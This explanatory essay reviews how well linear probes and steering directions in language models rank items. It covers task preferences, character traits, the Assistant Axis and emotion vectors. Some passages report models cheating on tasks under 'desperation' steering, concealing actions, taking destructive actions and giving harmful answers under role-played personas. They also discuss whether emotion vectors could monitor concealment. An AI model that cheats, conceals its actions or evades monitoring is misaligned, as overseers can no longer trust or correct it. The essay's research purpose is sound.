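Even among directions built for the same concept, the best one for reading may be a poor one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in means had 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, the probe directions had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means when side effects were equal. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them steered better than either, although this gain shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used matching texts. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best probe was.

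The earlier example of correlated noise helps explain this. The class means differed by (1, 0), but the best probe pointed along (1, −0.8). Adding a vector of length 1 in the probe's direction to a hidden state moves it only 0.78 along the difference in means, and also changes the second coordinate, where the class means do not differ.

A researcher may rank items with a probe because it separates the groups best, and then steer with the difference in means because it changes the output most. In that case, the steering result supports a different direction from the one that produced the ranking.

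Some directions steer well even though the answer they produce is hard to read. Nadaf built steering vectors for the 12 simple tasks by subtracting the average hidden state for prompts without worked examples from the average for prompts with 15 of them. Nadaf read the answer with the "logit lens", which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate hidden state. Success meant more than 10% accuracy. Both steering and reading succeeded in 58 of 72 combinations of task and model, only steering succeeded in ten, and only reading succeeded in three. A more powerful probe could read the answer in five of the ten.

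The largest gap on naming capital cities was in a Llama model, where steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens at most 5.6%. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the answer's first token. Nadaf attributes the gap to the vectors carrying an instruction, such as "name the capital", rather than the answer. The words the vectors pointed to were mostly nonsense, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the position of "France" along such a vector has no clear meaning, however well the vector steers.

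Many different directions can also have the same effect. Nadaf cites a finding by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner of more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour in a model. For exactly perpendicular directions, the squared cosines with any single "true" direction sum to at most 1, so the typical cosine for 800 of them can't exceed 1/√800, or about 0.035. If one direction were responsible for the behaviour, most of these vectors would be almost perpendicular to it and would have to be large to have an effect. The model may instead produce the same output in response to many different changes. Either way, if items vary equally in all dimensions, perpendicular directions give uncorrelated rankings, and the same steering result would "validate" hundreds of them.

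Separation along a direction does help predict which behaviours steering can change, though. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model, each with its own difference-in-means direction. When examples with and without the behaviour were better separated along this direction, steering had a larger average effect and backfired on fewer examples. This result compares behaviours with each other and does not test the order of items along any one direction. Seven ways of writing the training prompts also gave clearly different directions that steered about equally well.

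### An intervention that tests the order

A more direct test is to move one item to another item's position and check whether its behaviour changes to match. If p is the second item's projection, the new hidden state of the first is

h′ = h + (p − h · u)u.

In the job example, judge has a score of 5 and nurse has a score of 7. Along (1, 0), judge is at 5 and nurse is at 2, so moving judge to nurse's position lowers its score to 2, when it should rise to 7. Along (0, 1), the same move raises judge's score to 10, which is too high. Along the diagonal (1, 1), judge moves from (5, 0) to (6, 1) and its score becomes exactly 7. Only the diagonal passes, even though ordinary steering works along all three directions.

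Real models are not linear, so a researcher should expect an approximate match. Over many pairs of items that were not used to define the direction, larger moves up the ranking should produce larger changes in the predicted direction, and these changes should track the items' original differences in behaviour. The same moves along random directions with similar variance and an equal side effect on neutral text should match the items' behaviour less well. Most of the experiments above report averages over a whole set of texts, which can't replace this comparison.

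## Which projection rankings have held up against outside evidence?

Several projection rankings match evidence that was not used to build them, such as people's ratings or a model's later choices. The most convincing ones also hold for new kinds of items and different anchors, and they predict the evidence better than an obvious alternative, such as a text's topic, length or general pleasantness. Directions that predict which tasks a model prefers come closest to meeting all these criteria, although some of the results hold in only one model.

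### Human ratings of objects

*Semantic projection* (2018) projected word embeddings of objects onto scales such as size and danger, then compared the resulting order with people's ratings. The paper concludes that the method can recover many different features from one existing embedding, without a list of features fixed in advance. It leaves features with discrete values, such as an animal's number of legs, for later work.

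Ranking the same objects on several scales is a better test than ranking them on one, but only if the researcher also compares each projection with the ratings for the other scales. Suppose people order five animals by size as whale, horse, wolf, snake, mouse, and by danger as snake, wolf, whale, horse, mouse. These two orders have a correlation of only 0.1, but the single order whale, wolf, snake, horse, mouse has a correlation of 0.7 with the first and 0.6 with the second. An embedding that produced this order for every scale, perhaps because of word frequency, would seem to encode both size and danger. The sign that an embedding does encode both is that the size projection fits the size ratings better than the danger ratings, and the danger projection does the reverse.

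### Personality traits of fictional characters

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used a much larger set of human data, 77 million volunteer ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. For each of 385 scales, the researchers had a Qwen model respond to everyday scenarios as characters from each end of the scale, and took the difference between the two groups' mean representations.

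They first compared relations between traits. Two traits are similar in people's ratings if characters rated high on one tend to be rated high on the other, and similar in the model if their directions are similar. Across 73,920 pairs of traits, the two kinds of similarity correlated at 0.765. Shuffling the traits gave correlations near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

However, the model's directions also depended on human ratings, because the researchers used the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated characters on each scale as anchors. Traits that people rate alike will often share anchors, so their directions may be similar just because the model played the same characters. To check this, Geng and colleagues rebuilt the directions from the trait words alone. On the 220 traits that worked with every method, the correlation fell from 0.775 to 0.635. Shared anchors may explain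 part of the agreement, but most of it remained without them.

Directions for the same trait were also similar when computed from different anchors. Their median similarity across different pairs of characters was 0.595, compared with 0.003 for different traits. Directions averaged over two separate sets of five character pairs would have a similarity of about 0.88, by the calculation used earlier for gendered word pairs. This figure probably overstates how similar the directions would be with a completely new set of texts, because all the pairs used the same scenarios and trait words.

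Removing comparisons between near-synonyms lowered the main correlation only to 0.708, and removing the first principal component lowered it to 0.614. Removing that component does not rule out general pleasantness as an explanation, because it mainly separated knowledgeable from ignorant characters. Traits such as joyful–miserable and positive–negative lay along the second component, which the researchers left in place.

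Geng and colleagues then tested the directions on quoted dialogue from 256 characters who had not served as anchors. They scored each character's lines by their correlation with each trait direction. For a typical character, the scores on all 385 traits had a correlation of 0.328 with the human ratings, and the correlation was positive for 95% of characters.

These figures compare one character's scores across many traits, so they do not show that the model can order characters on any one trait. A model that gave every character the same profile could do as well. It would reach a correlation of 0.33 if that profile explained about 11% of the variance across traits in each character's ratings (√0.11 ≈ 0.33). This could plausibly happen because hidden states often share a large component, which can dominate every character's profile without distinguishing between characters.

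The permutation test for this result cannot rule out a shared profile, because it shuffles the traits in the same way for all characters. Comparing each character's scores with another character's ratings would be a better test. Geng and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to characters whose way of speaking misrepresents them, such as Little John, whose blunt lines score as cold. But a shared profile would also fit poorly for characters who differ from the norm.

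### Preferences between tasks

A model's own choices can also provide the outside ranking. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly let a model choose which of two tasks to complete. From these choices they estimated a utility μ for each task, so that the chance of choosing task A over task B is Φ(μ_A − μ_B), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the model chooses A about 84% of the time. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the hidden state after a prompt containing only that task.

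The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.867 in a Gemma model and 0.943 in a Qwen model. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as mathematics or fiction, out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872.

An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, shows how much of this comes from the content of the tasks. On new topics, the probe for the Gemma model had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for the same model before it was trained as an assistant and 0.35 for a small text encoder, which turns the task's text into a vector. Gilg and colleagues later found that their probes also outperformed a much larger encoder, by a wider margin on new topics than on familiar ones.

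The figure of 0.834 pools the predictions for all the topics, so it could be high even if the probe couldn't rank tasks within a topic. If differences between topics made up 70% of the variance in utilities, a probe that predicted only the average utility of each new topic would reach √0.7, or about 0.84. Predicting those averages for unfamiliar topics would still be an achievement.

Another experiment avoids this problem by averaging the correlations within each left-out topic. Gilg and colleagues repeatedly removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe, as in *Amnesic Probing*. The later probes were almost as good as the first on new tasks from familiar topics, but much worse on new topics. Several perpendicular directions can therefore rank tasks from familiar topics well, and testing only on those topics would not have shown which direction generalises to new ones.

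The direction also stayed fairly stable when the researchers left out one of the five task sources. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was between 0.71 and 0.96. The versions shared most of their training tasks, so this is a weaker test than building the direction from entirely separate data.

### Preferences under changed prompts

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe detects more than what a task is about by changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. They added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and measured how the model's choices and the probe's scores shifted. If the probe detected only the topic, its scores should have stayed the same. For tasks on the subject named, the two shifts had a correlation of about 0.95.

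That number mostly shows that the scores moved in the right direction. Suppose positive instructions shift both measures by 1 on average, negative ones by −1, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.23 around those averages. The correlation would then be 0.95 even if the two measures were unrelated within each group.

Re-estimating all the utilities under each instruction gives better evidence because it tests the order of all the tasks. In the earlier report, the new utilities correlated with the original ones at only 0.11, but the original probe still predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63.

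The probe also detected small changes. The researchers wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt, then changed one sentence from liking a subject to disliking it. Out of 50 tasks, the task about that subject had the largest shift in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

Results for an "evil" persona are more mixed. The Gemma probe normally scored replies to harmful requests 4.52 points below replies to harmless ones, but under the evil persona it scored them 1.15 points above. A probe on the large text encoder still scored them 1.01 points below, so the wording of the conversation does not easily explain the reversal. But the reversal did not occur in Qwen, or in Gemma when the researchers read the hidden state at the end of the user's message.

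The probe's correlation with the evil persona's own utilities was 0.243. The earlier report found −0.16 for a persona with the same name and a very similar description. The two studies differed in their tasks and in where they read the hidden state, but it is unclear why the sign changed. In a Qwen model fine-tuned to be sadistic, the correlation was −0.10.

Intervening on the models gave equally mixed results. Adding the direction to one task and subtracting it from the other almost completely controlled Gemma's choices, while a random direction had no effect. Steering did very little in Qwen, even though the probe predicted preferences better there. Removing the direction from Gemma left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, so Gemma can choose without it.

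The name "preference" may also be too narrow. The same probe scores true statements differently from false ones, with gaps of 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. The probe may measure a broader kind of approval that includes liking a task.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether their Assistant Axis, which runs from role-played characters to a model's default persona, predicts harmful behaviour. They gave a model one of 275 roles, asked an unrelated question and projected the reply onto the axis. They then continued the conversation with a harmful request, repeating this for 440 requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more harmful the next answer tended to be, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across 2,750 opening exchanges.

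The harmful answers count as outside evidence because they came later and another model judged them from their text. But the axis accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variance in how often harmful answers occurred. The roles also came from the list used to build the axis, so only the questions in the test were new.

The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but the model gives harmful answers more often as the demon. A rating of how wicked each role sounds might therefore predict harmful answers better than the axis does.

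The content of the conversation is another possible explanation. In a separate set of conversations, a text encoder's vector for the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists kept the model near the Assistant end, and emotional disclosures moved it away. This is consistent with the axis tracking persona, since messages that change a model's persona should predict its position. But it also means that a ranking of conversations along the axis is largely a ranking of what users have just written. A researcher could separate the effect of persona from that of the latest message by sending the same message after different conversations.

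Lu and colleagues also found that default replies lay close to one end of the first principal component of the roles, but nearer the middle of the next nine. They computed the components without the default replies, but their choice of role vectors may still explain the result. For many roles, they included a second vector for replies in which the model played the role but still called itself an AI. The first component may partly separate these replies from those in which the model fully adopted the role, which would put the default replies near one end.

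### Pleasant and unpleasant scenarios

A 2023 post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, tests how often the more pleasant of two short scenarios has the higher projection in a Llama 2 model. For example, forgetting a mask on a visit to a pet store is more pleasant than forgetting one on a visit to a nursing home. A direction from "Hate" to "Love" ranked about 78% of pairs correctly, and a linear probe ranked about 83% correctly. The post is useful mainly for its random baseline, an average of about 60% across ten random directions.

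The researchers reversed every direction that pointed towards lower utility, so even useless directions would average slightly above 50%. But with about 4,800 test pairs, chance would add less than one percentage point. The other nine points or so arise because random directions do tend to separate these pairs.

An average of 60% also implies that some random directions do much better. If the separation along random directions is normally distributed around zero, about one direction in 60 would be right for at least 78% of pairs, and one in 300 for at least 83%. The "Love" direction is therefore unusual, but less so than comparing its score with 50% suggests.

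The post does not compare the directions with a simple baseline such as text length. Some pairs differ only by an added sentence. In both of the post's examples of such pairs, the longer text is the more pleasant one, so a direction that tracked length would rank them correctly. Counting words across the whole dataset would show how many pairs length alone ranks correctly.

### Being on the right track

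*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) proposes an axis that represents a model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. The researchers wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. To compute the axis, they took the first paragraph after the player discovered the criterion and subtracted the mean representation of the text before the dash from the mean representation of the text after it.

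On 25 new criteria, the direction separated text before the key word or mark from text after it with an AUROC above 0.95. This result is weaker than it looks because the "after" text always comes later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position would also generalise to new criteria.

Position does not explain the results on other tasks as easily. When Jiang and colleagues asked a Qwen model whether its answer to a mathematics problem was correct, the projection was higher for "yes" than for "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the direction does not just detect agreement. Projections just before the model's reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. Solutions in which the model changed course also had lower projections than other solutions at the same point in the text.

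All these comparisons test the rankings against the model's own confidence. The correctness of computer code is a more independent test. Correct solutions tended to have higher projections than altered ones. But replacing variable names with single letters lowered the projection by 0.69 standard deviations, even though such code can still work, while real bugs and syntax errors were harder to distinguish from the original code. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difficulty to how similar the buggy code looks to the original. The direction may therefore respond partly to how normal or readable the code looks.

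Jiang and colleagues also built a "boundary" axis, which contrasts whole paragraphs after the first positive feedback with those before it. They trained models to prefer a particular word and checked how often each axis ranked it above the alternatives. On the boundary axis, the word rose both in the user's list of options and in the model's answer. On the value axis, it hardly rose in the list, but the share of trials in which it ranked first in the answer increased from 24.1% to 35.9%. The researchers conclude that one axis measures how good something is and the other measures confidence in the model's own progress. Both began as plausible measures of "value", so a reader could not have predicted either ranking from that name alone.

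### How the tests compare

This table lists the closest each study came to four tests of its ranking.

| Ranking | New items | Direction built another way | Outside criterion | Rival explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task preferences | New topics | One source of tasks left out | The model's choices | Content of the text |
| Character traits | New characters | Other characters, or none | Human ratings | Near-synonyms and the first component |
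| Assistant Axis | New questions, same roles | First principal component | Later harmful answers | Content of the user's message, in other conversations |
| Pleasant scenarios | New pairs | Six methods | Labelled pairs | Random directions only |
| Value axis | New criteria, mathematics and code | Boundary axis, with different results | Stated confidence and altered code | Agreement with the question |

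Human ratings are the most independent of these criteria. A model's choices and statements come from the same network as its hidden states, so they can confirm that a direction tracks the model's behaviour, but not that researchers have labelled that behaviour correctly. If a model's stated confidence depends on how familiar a problem is, a direction for familiarity will predict that stated confidence.

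### Emotion vectors

Anthropic's emotion vectors are a disputed case. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built 171 directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories the model had written about particular human emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) summarises the evidence for them. The directions respond to relevant situations outside the original stories, whether those situations involve a fictional character, the user or the model itself. Their arrangement resembles a common psychological map of emotions by pleasantness and arousal. Steering along them also changes behaviour; for example, adding "desperation" makes the model more likely to cheat on a task.

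Peiris objects that this evidence fits another explanation equally well. The model may represent situations that people describe in emotional words, such as having few options left or being watched. Projecting hidden states onto 171 human labels would then recover whatever correlates with the labels and miss everything perpendicular to them.

The usual evidence cannot distinguish desperation from a lack of options, as a small example shows. Suppose one coordinate represents desperation, another represents a lack of options, and both are 1 in the desperate stories and 0 in the others. The difference in means is then (1, 1). A calm character with no options, at (0, 1), has the same projection onto this direction as a desperate character with plenty of options, at (1, 0). Steering along (1, 1) changes both coordinates, so either change could cause the cheating.

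Peiris supports the situational explanation with Anthropic's published results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's "desperation" projection rose while it tried to prove something unprovable and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Its "satisfied" and "hopeful" projections rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris thinks satisfaction with a wrong proof would be anomalous if the vectors represented emotions, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers too.

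A second argument is that steering towards desperation increased cheating without making the text sound desperate, whereas steering away from calm increased cheating and made the text agitated. This suggests that behaviour can change without a matching change in tone. It does not show that the desperation vector represents a situation, because an emotion could also affect a decision without affecting the tone.

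The third argument concerns destructive actions. Positive emotion vectors made them more common, and negative ones made them less common. A "perfectionist" direction, which represents a personality trait rather than an emotion, had the same restraining effect as "paranoia". This fits a shared representation of careful, risky work better than two separate emotions, although different internal changes can also produce the same behaviour.

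The situational explanation is also hard to refute, since one can find a situation to match almost any result. Peiris reports no new experiments but proposes some. One is to measure the emotion vectors during episodes where the model concealed its actions, which Anthropic had already analysed with other tools. If the vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were active, monitoring emotions would miss that behaviour, but this result would not show what the vectors represent in other episodes.

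Peiris also suggests calculating the cosines between the concealment features and their nearest emotion vectors, which requires only existing directions. Anthropic did this for a feature for unsafe code and found a cosine of about 0.13 with each of its ten nearest emotion vectors, so each vector accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

To test the ranking itself, researchers could write stories that vary emotion and situation separately, so that some calm characters and some desperate ones have a way out and others don't. If the "desperation" direction represents the emotion, the desperate characters should rank highest whether or not they have a way out. If it represents the situation, the characters without a way out should rank highest even when they are calm.
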